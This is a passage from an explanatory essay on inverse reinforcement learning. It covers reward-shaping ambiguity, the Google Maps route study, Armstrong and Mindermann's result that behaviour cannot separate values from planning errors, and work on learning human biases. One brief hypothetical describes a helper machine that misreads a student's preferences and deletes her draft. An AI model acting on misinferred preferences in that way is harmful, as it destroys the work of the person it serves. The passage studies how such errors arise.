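where the sum runs over all the actions b available in the state and σ is the amount of noise. If there are two actions, one is better by 1, and σ is 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. If σ is 0.5, the figure is 88%. An observer who knows σ can work backwards from a frequency of 73% to a difference of 1. A reward of zero no longer explains everything, because it predicts that Dora will move in half of all hours.

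In practice, the observer describes each action by a few features, such as the length of a road and its speed limit, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that matching the average total of each feature in someone's behaviour is enough to imitate a person with such a reward. Many policies match these totals. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming any pattern the data do not require. That policy follows the exponential formula above.

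The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the noisily rational policy they imply. It then calculates how much of each feature an agent following that policy would accumulate. If real drivers spend more time on motorways than the simulated ones, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways, and if they spend less, it lowers that weight. It repeats these steps until the simulated totals match the real ones. The resulting weights also make the observed choices most probable.

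More data improve this estimate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for weighted rewards of this kind, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations cut it to about a quarter. However, the paper's measure of error gives little weight to combinations of features that hardly affect behaviour, and none to those that don't affect it at all.

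### The same mathematics in economics

Economists reached this model independently. In 1987 John Rust, later the co-author of the survey with Rawat, extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to sequences of choices, such as when to replace the engine of a bus. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice. (Control engineers were earlier than either group. Rudolf Kálmán asked in 1964 when a given control system could be regarded as optimal.)

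The economists' agent always does what is best for it, but it has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. Dora might go back to the near café one afternoon because a friend is there. Maximum-entropy IRL can instead derive the noise by giving the agent a bonus for randomness itself, as though Dora liked to vary her routine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same probabilities for everything the observer records if the hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution and the bonus has the matching size.

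Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would value randomness for its own sake. These are good grounds for thinking Dora has hidden reasons for her choices, but they come from outside the data. Even an observer whose model fit her choices perfectly could not tell from them whether she has hidden reasons or a taste for variety.

The size of the noise, σ, causes a similar difficulty, as it did with the students' beliefs about the cages. Doubling both σ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities the same, so researchers usually set σ to 1 and measure rewards relative to it.

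### Liking the café or liking the trip

Even with the noise, the transitions and the discount factor all known, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × Σ h(s') × p(s'|s,a) − h(s)

An agent with this reward behaves exactly as before. The new term is the discounted h of the next state minus the h of the current state. Computer scientists call this change potential-based reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it never alters the best policy.

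Let h be 0 at the near café and 10 at the far one. Since β is 0.9, moving from near to far gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying at the far café loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Moving back to the near café loses 10, and staying there changes nothing. If we add these amounts to Dora's rewards, we get the rewards of a different person, Emil.

| Action | Dora's reward | Change | Emil's reward | Long-run value for Dora | Long-run value for Emil |
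|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the near café | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Move to the far café | −1 | +9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay at the far café | 1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Move back to the near café | −1 | −10 | −11 | 6.2 | −3.8 |

At the near café, both of them prefer moving to staying by 0.8. At the far café, both prefer staying to moving by 3.8. They therefore follow the same policy, and if they are noisily rational they also depart from it equally often. (The long-run values in the table are for agents who never slip. Noise changes the values but not the fact that Dora's and Emil's differences match.)

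Dora likes sitting in the far café and slightly dislikes moving. Emil doesn't care which café he sits in, but he loves the trip to the far one and hates the trip back so much that he stays there. Both go to the far café and stay, so no amount of watching would show an observer which of them has which preferences.

The extra rewards don't change Emil's choices because they always cancel out. He gains 9 by moving to the far café. If he stays there, he loses 1 in every later hour, and those losses are together worth 9 at the time he sets off. If he turns straight back, he loses 10 an hour later, which is also worth 9 when he sets off. In general, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, h(s). Choices depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so shaping leaves them unchanged.

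Dora's policy consists of two numbers, her chance of moving from each café, but her reward function has four. The policy therefore leaves two numbers free, which correspond to h at each café. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity once the transitions, discount factor and noise are given. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues write every reward function that fits a policy as σ × log π(a|s) plus a shaping term. They use least squares to pick one of these functions as a representative, and say that this leaves the ambiguity in place.

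The logarithm of each action's probability is thus always a solution on its own. If Dora moves from the near café 70% of the time, an observer can give moving a reward of log 0.7 and staying a reward of log 0.3, do the same for the far café, and fit her behaviour perfectly. These rewards only restate how often she does each thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance can be explained this way. A perfect fit in a single environment is therefore no evidence that the agent is rational.

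Such a reward can still be useful. The same paper proves that all the reward functions that fit a policy give the same difference in value between any two ways of acting, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Under both Dora's and Emil's rewards, moving to the far café for good is worth 8 more than never leaving the near one. An adviser could therefore use either reward to suggest a better routine to either person.

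### When the surroundings change

Suppose the far café starts making customers leave after an hour, and a free shuttle takes them back to the near one. Dora would now lose 1 by moving and gain a single hour worth 1, which is worth only 0.9 to her when she sets out, so she stays at the near café. Emil gets 8 for every trip out and no longer has to make the trip back himself, so he goes out again and again.

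The two reward functions predict different behaviour because the shaping term depends on where actions used to lead. The observer calculated Emil's −1 for an hour at the far café by assuming that anyone who stayed would still be there afterwards. Once the shuttle starts running, the extra rewards no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous car whose designers estimate its reward function from city driving. If the estimate mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the country.

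This matters for psychology as well as prediction, because when we say what someone wants, we usually mean something that stays the same when circumstances change. A reward function that stops fitting a person's behaviour once a shuttle service starts is therefore a poor description of what they want.

### What removes the ambiguity

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. In Kang's version of the proof, the observer assumes that this anchor action has a reward of zero. The observer can then use the frequencies of the other actions to calculate how much better or worse than the anchor they are in the long run, and the frequency of the anchor to calculate the long-run value of each state. Subtracting the discounted value of the future from each action's long-run value gives its immediate reward.

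Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". The assumption is harmless if the observer only wants to describe behaviour in the setting where it was recorded. But suppose an observer watches Dora and assumes that sitting in any café is worth zero. The calculation gives exactly Emil's rewards. Because these fit her behaviour perfectly, the observer would conclude that Dora loves the trip and would expect her to ride the shuttle all day.

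Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any point. The researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story. In medicine, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests that an observer might measure doctors' rewards relative to the results of standard care, but this requires data on patients' outcomes as well as doctors' actions.

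Another remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, not the action. For the two cafés, this means that moving is in itself neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Any h that differs between the cafés would make the reward depend on whether the person moves, so h must be constant, which adds the same amount to every reward. Unlike the anchor, this assumption can be shown to be false. It implies that a person's preference for the far café is equally strong at either café, but Dora's is 0.8 at one and 3.8 at the other.

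Justin Fu and colleagues used state-only rewards, which depend on the agent's situation and not on its action, in adversarial IRL, a method that trains a program to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Rawat and Rust describe one of the group's tests on a simulated four-legged ant. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by ordinary imitation failed completely, but one that used the recovered reward could learn to crawl. Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to find the right reward only if rewards are state-only, the result of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. These conditions are hard to meet for human behaviour because people often care about what they do as well as where they end up.

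An observer can also watch the agent in more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transitions are different enough. The cafés before and after the shuttle meet this condition: working through the four actions shows that a function h is invisible in both environments only if it has the same value at every café. But the observer must assume that Dora wants the same things after the change and that she understands the new rules. With limited data, the estimate can also be far off if the two environments are nearly alike.

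The remaining constant doesn't affect the choices of someone who goes from café to café forever, but it can matter if the agent's actions determine when the task ends. For example, adding the same amount to the reward for every road segment would make a driver who had been taking the shortest route more willing to take one with more segments.

Finally, an observer can compare agents who plan different distances ahead. Jiayu Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. If Dora cared only about the present hour, she would stay at the near café, since she would lose 1 by moving. An equally impatient Emil would set off at once to get his 8. The observer has to find people who plan different distances ahead and assume that they otherwise want the same things.

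These assumptions are sometimes close enough to the truth. In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of this kind using only the control group of a field experiment. Rawat and Rust note that it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the control group's data, because reward functions that fit those data equally well could have predicted different responses to the treatment.

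### Route preferences in Google Maps

The Google Maps project, with 110 million trips and a reward function of 360 million parameters, is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) treated each road segment as a state and each turn as an action. Each trip ended at its destination, and they did not discount its later parts. The recorded features of a road included its expected travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type.

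Learning rewards was more practical than learning a policy because a single set of road rewards works for every destination, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each one. The team could calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

The reported 16 to 24% improvement is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, a system that considered only travel time matched 39% of trips. Adding manually designed penalties raised this to 43%, and the learned rewards raised it to about 50%, which is 16% higher than with the penalties. The 24% is for two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities, where exact matches rose from about 45% to 56%. A route that did not match exactly could still share many roads with the real one.

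The results show that people's routes depend on more than estimated travel time, in ways regular enough for a program to learn. They reveal less about how people plan. In the smaller set of cities, Barnes and colleagues compared several methods using the same type of reward function. One assumed noisy choices throughout the trip, another assumed noise only at the next turn, and their own assumed noisy choices for a limited number of turns followed by the best remaining route. These three methods matched 50.1%, 49.9% and 50.3% of driving trips, while a method that assumed no noise matched 46.8%. The trips therefore give some reason to include noise, but little evidence of how far ahead it extends.

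Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same trips. For example, some drivers might dislike every metre of climbing and enjoy every metre of descent just as much. Every route between two places has the same net change in height, so these drivers would choose the same routes as drivers who do not care about hills. This is reward shaping with h equal to minus the altitude, and even trips to every possible destination would not distinguish the two groups.

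The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many were probably following a route Google had suggested. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cautions that routes selected by a platform need not reveal the population's preferences. A reward function fitted to these trips may partly describe Google's earlier recommendations and people's willingness to accept them.

The same review lists six possible reasons for a detour around a toll road. The driver may want to save money, have to drop a child at school by a certain time, lack a suitable vehicle, have incomplete information, or be avoiding congestion, or the GPS record may have a gap. An unrestricted reward function could represent any of these as a dislike of the toll road. It could still be used to recommend good routes while the roads and traffic stay much the same. Observing how drivers respond when the toll changes would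 be a better way to learn whether they mind paying it.

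## What if the agent may be irrational?

Dora and Emil plan well apart from random slips, and the observer knows this. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and keep making the same mistake. An observer who allows for these failings has to use one policy to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour.

Suppose Farid plays chess with his niece every Sunday and always loses. In one game he takes a pawn with his queen, and three moves later his niece traps the queen. He may want to win but look only one move ahead. He may want his niece to win and have seen the trap coming. Or he may not care about the result. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no number of games can show which explanation is right unless the observer also assumes something about how Farid plans.

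### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer as much information about behaviour as possible. The observer knows Farid's whole policy, including what he would do in positions that never arise, so watching him play would teach the observer nothing new. A state can also include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can cover how Farid learns from earlier games.

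Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. With this planner, Farid would make the same moves whether he wanted to win, to lose, or to get his knights into the corners. The policy hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

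A free shuttle between the cafés was enough to distinguish Dora from Emil because both would plan well under the new conditions. But a planner that ignores rewards can respond to a shuttle in any way, so even an observer who knew how someone would respond to every possible change could not rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function directly from the policy π. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward. The second combines a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action π takes and 0 to every other action, with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third combines −R_π, which gives −1 for following π, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

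Reversing works for any pair, not just the greedy one. The negative of a planner p is the planner −p given by −p(R) = p(−R), which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. The last row of the table reverses the first in this way.

| What Farid wants | How he plans | Why he takes the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead | Gaining a pawn looks good |
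| To lose | Looks several moves ahead | He sees that he will lose his queen |
| Nothing | Makes the moves in his policy regardless | It is the move in his policy |
| To make exactly the moves in his policy | Takes the highest immediate reward | This move earns 1 and the others 0 |
| To avoid the moves in his policy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | This move earns −1 and the others 0 |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead and picks what seems worst for his aim | Gaining a pawn looks bad to someone who wants to lose |

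### What a wrong guess can cost

The differences matter to anyone who wants to help Farid. A helper should warn him about the trap if he wants to win, but keep quiet if he wants his niece to win.

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

A policy's regret under a reward function is how much less expected total reward it achieves than the best policy would. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to a helper who knows nothing about the person's planner. Every reward function then fits the person's behaviour, so the helper can't rule out one that makes its regret this large.

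We can see why by comparing a reward function with its negative. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose a policy π′ has that regret under R′. The helper's regrets under R′ and −R′ add up to V*(R′) + V*(−R′), because the value of the helper's own policy cancels. The second term is at least −V(π′, R′), because π′ is one of the available policies. The sum is therefore at least V*(R′) − V(π′, R′), which is M, so at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more.

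For example, suppose a helper chooses Farid's moves and can bring about any result. The result Farid wants is worth 1, the opposite result −1, and a draw 0. Helping him win when he wanted to lose has a regret of 2. Forcing a draw guarantees a regret of 1, half the maximum, and no other policy guarantees less.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Results of this kind often disappear once we assume that simpler explanations are more probable. Nobody would ordinarily believe that Farid wants to make exactly the moves he makes, one by one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this explanation is not complicated enough for that assumption to rule it out.

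We can measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program for any planner and reward function that fit a policy also gives us a program for the policy, since we only need to apply the planner to the reward function. A fitting pair therefore can't be much shorter than the policy. We can also turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs by adding a short instruction, such as "do this whatever the reward is", so those pairs can't be much longer than the policy.

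Suppose the shortest program for Farid's policy takes a million bits, and each of these conversions takes at most 100 bits. Every pair that fits then needs at least 999,900 bits, while each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100, so no fitting pair can be more than 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a short instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are comparably complex. Even an observer who had found the right explanation of Farid's behaviour could not use simplicity to rule out an explanation that reverses all his preferences.

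These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the conversions are short. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation of Farid is the single symbol 0 and all others are enormously long, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes such languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help much. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if planners may read the program that computes the reward.

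However, an explanation that is close to the shortest can still be much less probable than the shortest. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. To show that a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs over the explanation we would accept, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the accepted explanation is considerably longer than those pairs. They conjecture this and argue for it, but don't prove it.

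Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for various goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such details; with the indifferent planner, for example, nothing the person does is a mistake.

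Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If such judgements depend on culture and circumstances, the policy alone probably does not determine them. A reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after they explained it.

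### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if this reasoning worked, it would work against physics too. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions, much as a planner acts on a reward function. We could also say that the universe began as an empty void, with a single law listing everything that happens, or that the initial conditions already contained the whole of history and the laws do nothing. Neither account is much longer than the shortest description of that history. The real laws are complicated and physicists are still looking for them, but few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to them.

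Kokotajlo also suggested that the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. The shortest way to write down all of Farid's moves might be to describe a man who wants to win and looks one move ahead. The degenerate pairs would then contain this description plus an extra instruction, making them slightly longer. Showing that the intended pair is very complex would then prove little, because every other pair that fits would be at least as complex. Kokotajlo did not claim that this was true, and he suspected that simplicity was insufficient for other reasons, but he objected that the arguments for the conjecture had not ruled this possibility out.

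Stuart Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, and that the equivalent for a person is finding their policy. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists could finish their work, but someone who knew Farid's entire policy would still have to decide which of his moves were mistakes. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions to work out what would have happened if the conditions had been different.

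Armstrong compared the lengths of the two kinds of pair to those of two compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed one. The second file must be longer unless the second picture is easy to compute from the first. Similarly, a reasonable pair gives both Farid's policy and a detailed record of his biases. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove, because the record might be easy to compute from the policy. Armstrong accepted that it might, but thought that someone would probably have found a simple method by now.

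Armstrong's other answer was the sign reversal, which does not depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo replied that we can add two cancelling minus signs to a theory in any field, and simplicity still works elsewhere. In physics, though, it makes no difference which version we choose. Engineers would build the same radios if physicists swapped the names of positive and negative charge throughout their theories, whereas a helper that swapped what Farid wants for its opposite would work against him. We also can't rely on the extra minus signs to make the wrong version longer, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short instructions.

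As with the walk to the café, an observer can predict Farid's moves without separating his wants from his mistakes. The observer has to separate them only to say what Farid values, judge how well he pursues it, or help him.

People distinguish each other's goals from their mistakes all the time, and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share normative assumptions about goals and mistakes. For instance, we assume that someone playing chess probably wants to win, and that a trap three moves deep is easy to miss. Armstrong thinks the distinction seems simple to us only because we can't switch off our theory of mind, which is very hard to express in code. He accepts that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but expects others almost as bad to take their place.

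### Assuming a particular bias

Researchers have tried several ways of supplying the missing assumptions. Evans and colleagues specified particular biases in advance, including hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value immediate rewards disproportionately. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but thirty days later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Someone who divides each amount by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days' delay will behave like this. At first, the $110 is worth 15.3 to them and the $100 is worth 14.3, but thirty days later the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100.

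*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes two agents with this bias. The naive agent sets off towards a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. An observer who knows about the bias can explain the detour, which would be a strange choice for an agent with stable preferences.

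An agent's preferences are sometimes easier to infer if it has a known bias than if it is rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of an agent standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its move which reward it values more. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the reward it prefers.

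An agent's ignorance can reveal just as much about its preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person choosing between two actions, each of which delivers an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action. But a beginner who likes apples will tend to repeat an action that gave them one, which shows an observer which fruit they prefer. In another simulation, the possible rewards differed only by shaping, like Dora's and Emil's. Watching an experienced agent did not help show which reward was correct, but watching one of the learners was enough to identify it.

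The observer must know that the agent is learning, though. Giles and Chan also simulated an agent on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with an initial probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was fixed, the probability of the true reward function was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations.

Assuming the wrong bias can also be worse than getting a number slightly wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, then works through the night and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and a machine designed to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

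### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much error an observer can tolerate. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied an observer who has unlimited data but may have the wrong model of how the agent plans. They count the inferred reward function as close enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

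They found that an observer who assumes perfect rationality is very sensitive to error, while one who assumes noisy rationality can tolerate at least a moderate amount. By the more lenient test, assuming noisy rationality gives the right answer when the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. This condition can easily fail in Farid's games. If he falls for the same trap almost every time, the observer will infer that he likes it.

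None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. Suppose someone refuses to make an effort with a disutility of 1 to get a treat ten hours later. If their hourly discount factor is 0.9, the treat may be worth as much as 2.9 to them. An observer who assumes 0.99 will conclude that it is worth no more than 1.1. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, so this is also a problem in practice.

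Skalse and Abate classify an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, but they don't measure how far apart the two are. A 2023 result by Hong and colleagues suggests that the distance can be large. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as showing that, when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

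### Learning the biases from examples

An observer might try to learn a person's biases from data instead of guessing them. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grid mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The six kinds of agent were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and the two hyperbolic discounters. Each also had a noisy version. The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way in every maze, and used a neural network to represent its planner.

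In one method, the network learned from 7,000 policies whose rewards the researchers revealed, and then had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In a second method, the researchers revealed no rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent. The network then adjusted both its planner and its reward estimates to fit the observed agent's behaviour. The initial training builds in the normative assumption that the observed agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. The researchers also tried the second method without that training.

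They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves in mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

| How the observer gets the planner | Reward recovered, average over all agents | Correct predictions of the optimal agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
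| Assumes it is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learns it with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method with no normative assumption predicted the agent's actions best but was almost useless for finding out what the agent wanted. It also recovered the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that its reward estimates hardly depended on which agent's behaviour it was given.

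Learning the planner introduced errors, because the network only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an almost exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning, they recovered 98% of the optimal agent's reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. This calculation also did better for every biased agent without noise, even though it wrongly assumed that they planned near-optimally. But it recovered only 9% of the reward for the noisily rational agent.

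Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without a model of the planner. They prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the network's estimates approach the best possible from the behaviour given. New behaviour must come from the same source as the training examples. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the network can only average them, weighted by how common each was in training.

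They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each, and 10,000 situations per task labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal without the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The network also performed well when the demonstrations consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each wrong place corresponded to a single right one. It performed close to the maximum for all twelve of Shah's agents.

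The labelled examples solve the sign problem. If Farid's games came with reliable labels saying that he wanted to win, the network would learn that losing like this goes with wanting to win. In these experiments the researchers chose the rewards, so they knew the labels were right. For real people, someone has to decide what each person in the training examples wanted, and that decision again requires normative assumptions.

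### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts estimated both unknowns at once, without labels. They had three language models play three games about sharing costs or resources with a scripted partner. In one, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund. Contributing raises total earnings but lowers the contributor's own. They told the language models the partner's rule so that mistaken beliefs about the partner would not distort the results.

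A small contribution might mean that a language model gives little weight to its partner's earnings or that it does not plan ahead. Abels and colleagues represented a player's preferences as weights on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, and represented imperfect planning with five other numbers: how reliably the player picks the better option, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its choices, and how often it chooses at random.

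They also instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and for most of these they could compare the inferred weights with the instructed ones. The correlation between the two was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, though individual estimates could be far off. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.42 in one about a shared resource.

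Models that estimated preferences and planning together predicted new choices better than models that assumed nearly perfect planning and estimated only preferences. When applied to a different game without refitting, the jointly estimated models usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a model that assumed perfect planning and was given the instructed priorities. This is evidence that the estimates captured something stable about how the language models choose.

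Joint estimation doesn't show that the researchers divided behaviour correctly into preferences and mistakes, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not establish a unique separation". Their model has normative assumptions of its own. It assumes that a player chooses options it values more at least as often as those it values less, and never prefers a worse environment for its own sake. These assumptions exclude the sign reversal before the analysis begins. The starting probabilities also favour far-sighted, nearly optimal planning, so the model attributes behaviour to mistakes only when the data support that explanation.

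### Indifference or inattention?

Even a choice between two options raises the same difficulty. If people choose each option about half the time, they may value the two equally, or they may not have noticed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by

log odds of choosing the first option = η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better the first option would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays to the comparison, and η is any habit or default that favours one option. (This β is not a discount factor.) A large difference with little attention gives the same odds as a small difference with plenty. If the defaults are unknown, any set of values fits any set of choices, and collecting more choices doesn't change that.

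Uneven attention can reverse the ranking inferred from people's choices. Suppose option A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right in every comparison, but the standard method of fitting a single score to each option ranks B first, because B's high win rate against C raises its score above A's.

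Xing looked for signs of such distortion in people's votes on which of two language models gave the better answer. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results could not come from any single scale of quality, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant, but inattention is only one possible cause. Combining votes from many people on many questions could produce the same pattern by itself.

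A second data set includes response times as well as choices. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was. One person's choices could be six times as sensitive to this difference as another's. Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. A response time carried 0.035 bits about its size, since response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Response times are also physical behaviour, so an observer who records only the final choice loses this information.

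## How much do people's movements and faces reveal?

People often feel they can tell what someone wants from a few seconds of movement. Some psychologists test whether a model can reproduce observers' judgements, while others test whether those judgements match what the observed person intended or felt. Minds look much easier to read in the first kind of study, because observers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

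### A student looks for lunch

Bayesian theory of mind is the idea that people use a model of a rational agent to infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions. The observer imagines an agent with certain beliefs and desires, works out the path it would take, compares that path with the one they saw, and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely those beliefs and desires are.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, using animations of a hungry student. Three food trucks visit his campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. As he leaves his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean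 one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, people who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

We can see why by working out what students with other beliefs and desires would have done.

| What he likes, in order | What he expects in the far spot | What he would do |
|---|---|---|
| Korean first | Anything | Stop at the Korean truck |
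| Lebanese first | The Lebanese truck | Walk round and stay there |
| Mexican, then Korean | Nothing | Stop at the Korean truck |
| Mexican, then Lebanese | The Mexican truck | Walk round and settle for Lebanese |
| Mexican, then Korean | The Mexican truck | Walk round and come back |

Only the last student takes the observed path. Baker and colleagues' model makes the same comparison with degrees of belief and desire. For a single step it uses

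P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

where S is the situation, V is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, D is his desires and A is his action. Reading from the right, the model starts with a prior that spreads probability roughly evenly over possible beliefs and desires. It then works out what is in the student's line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and assumes that he makes a noisily rational choice in which every step costs him a little.

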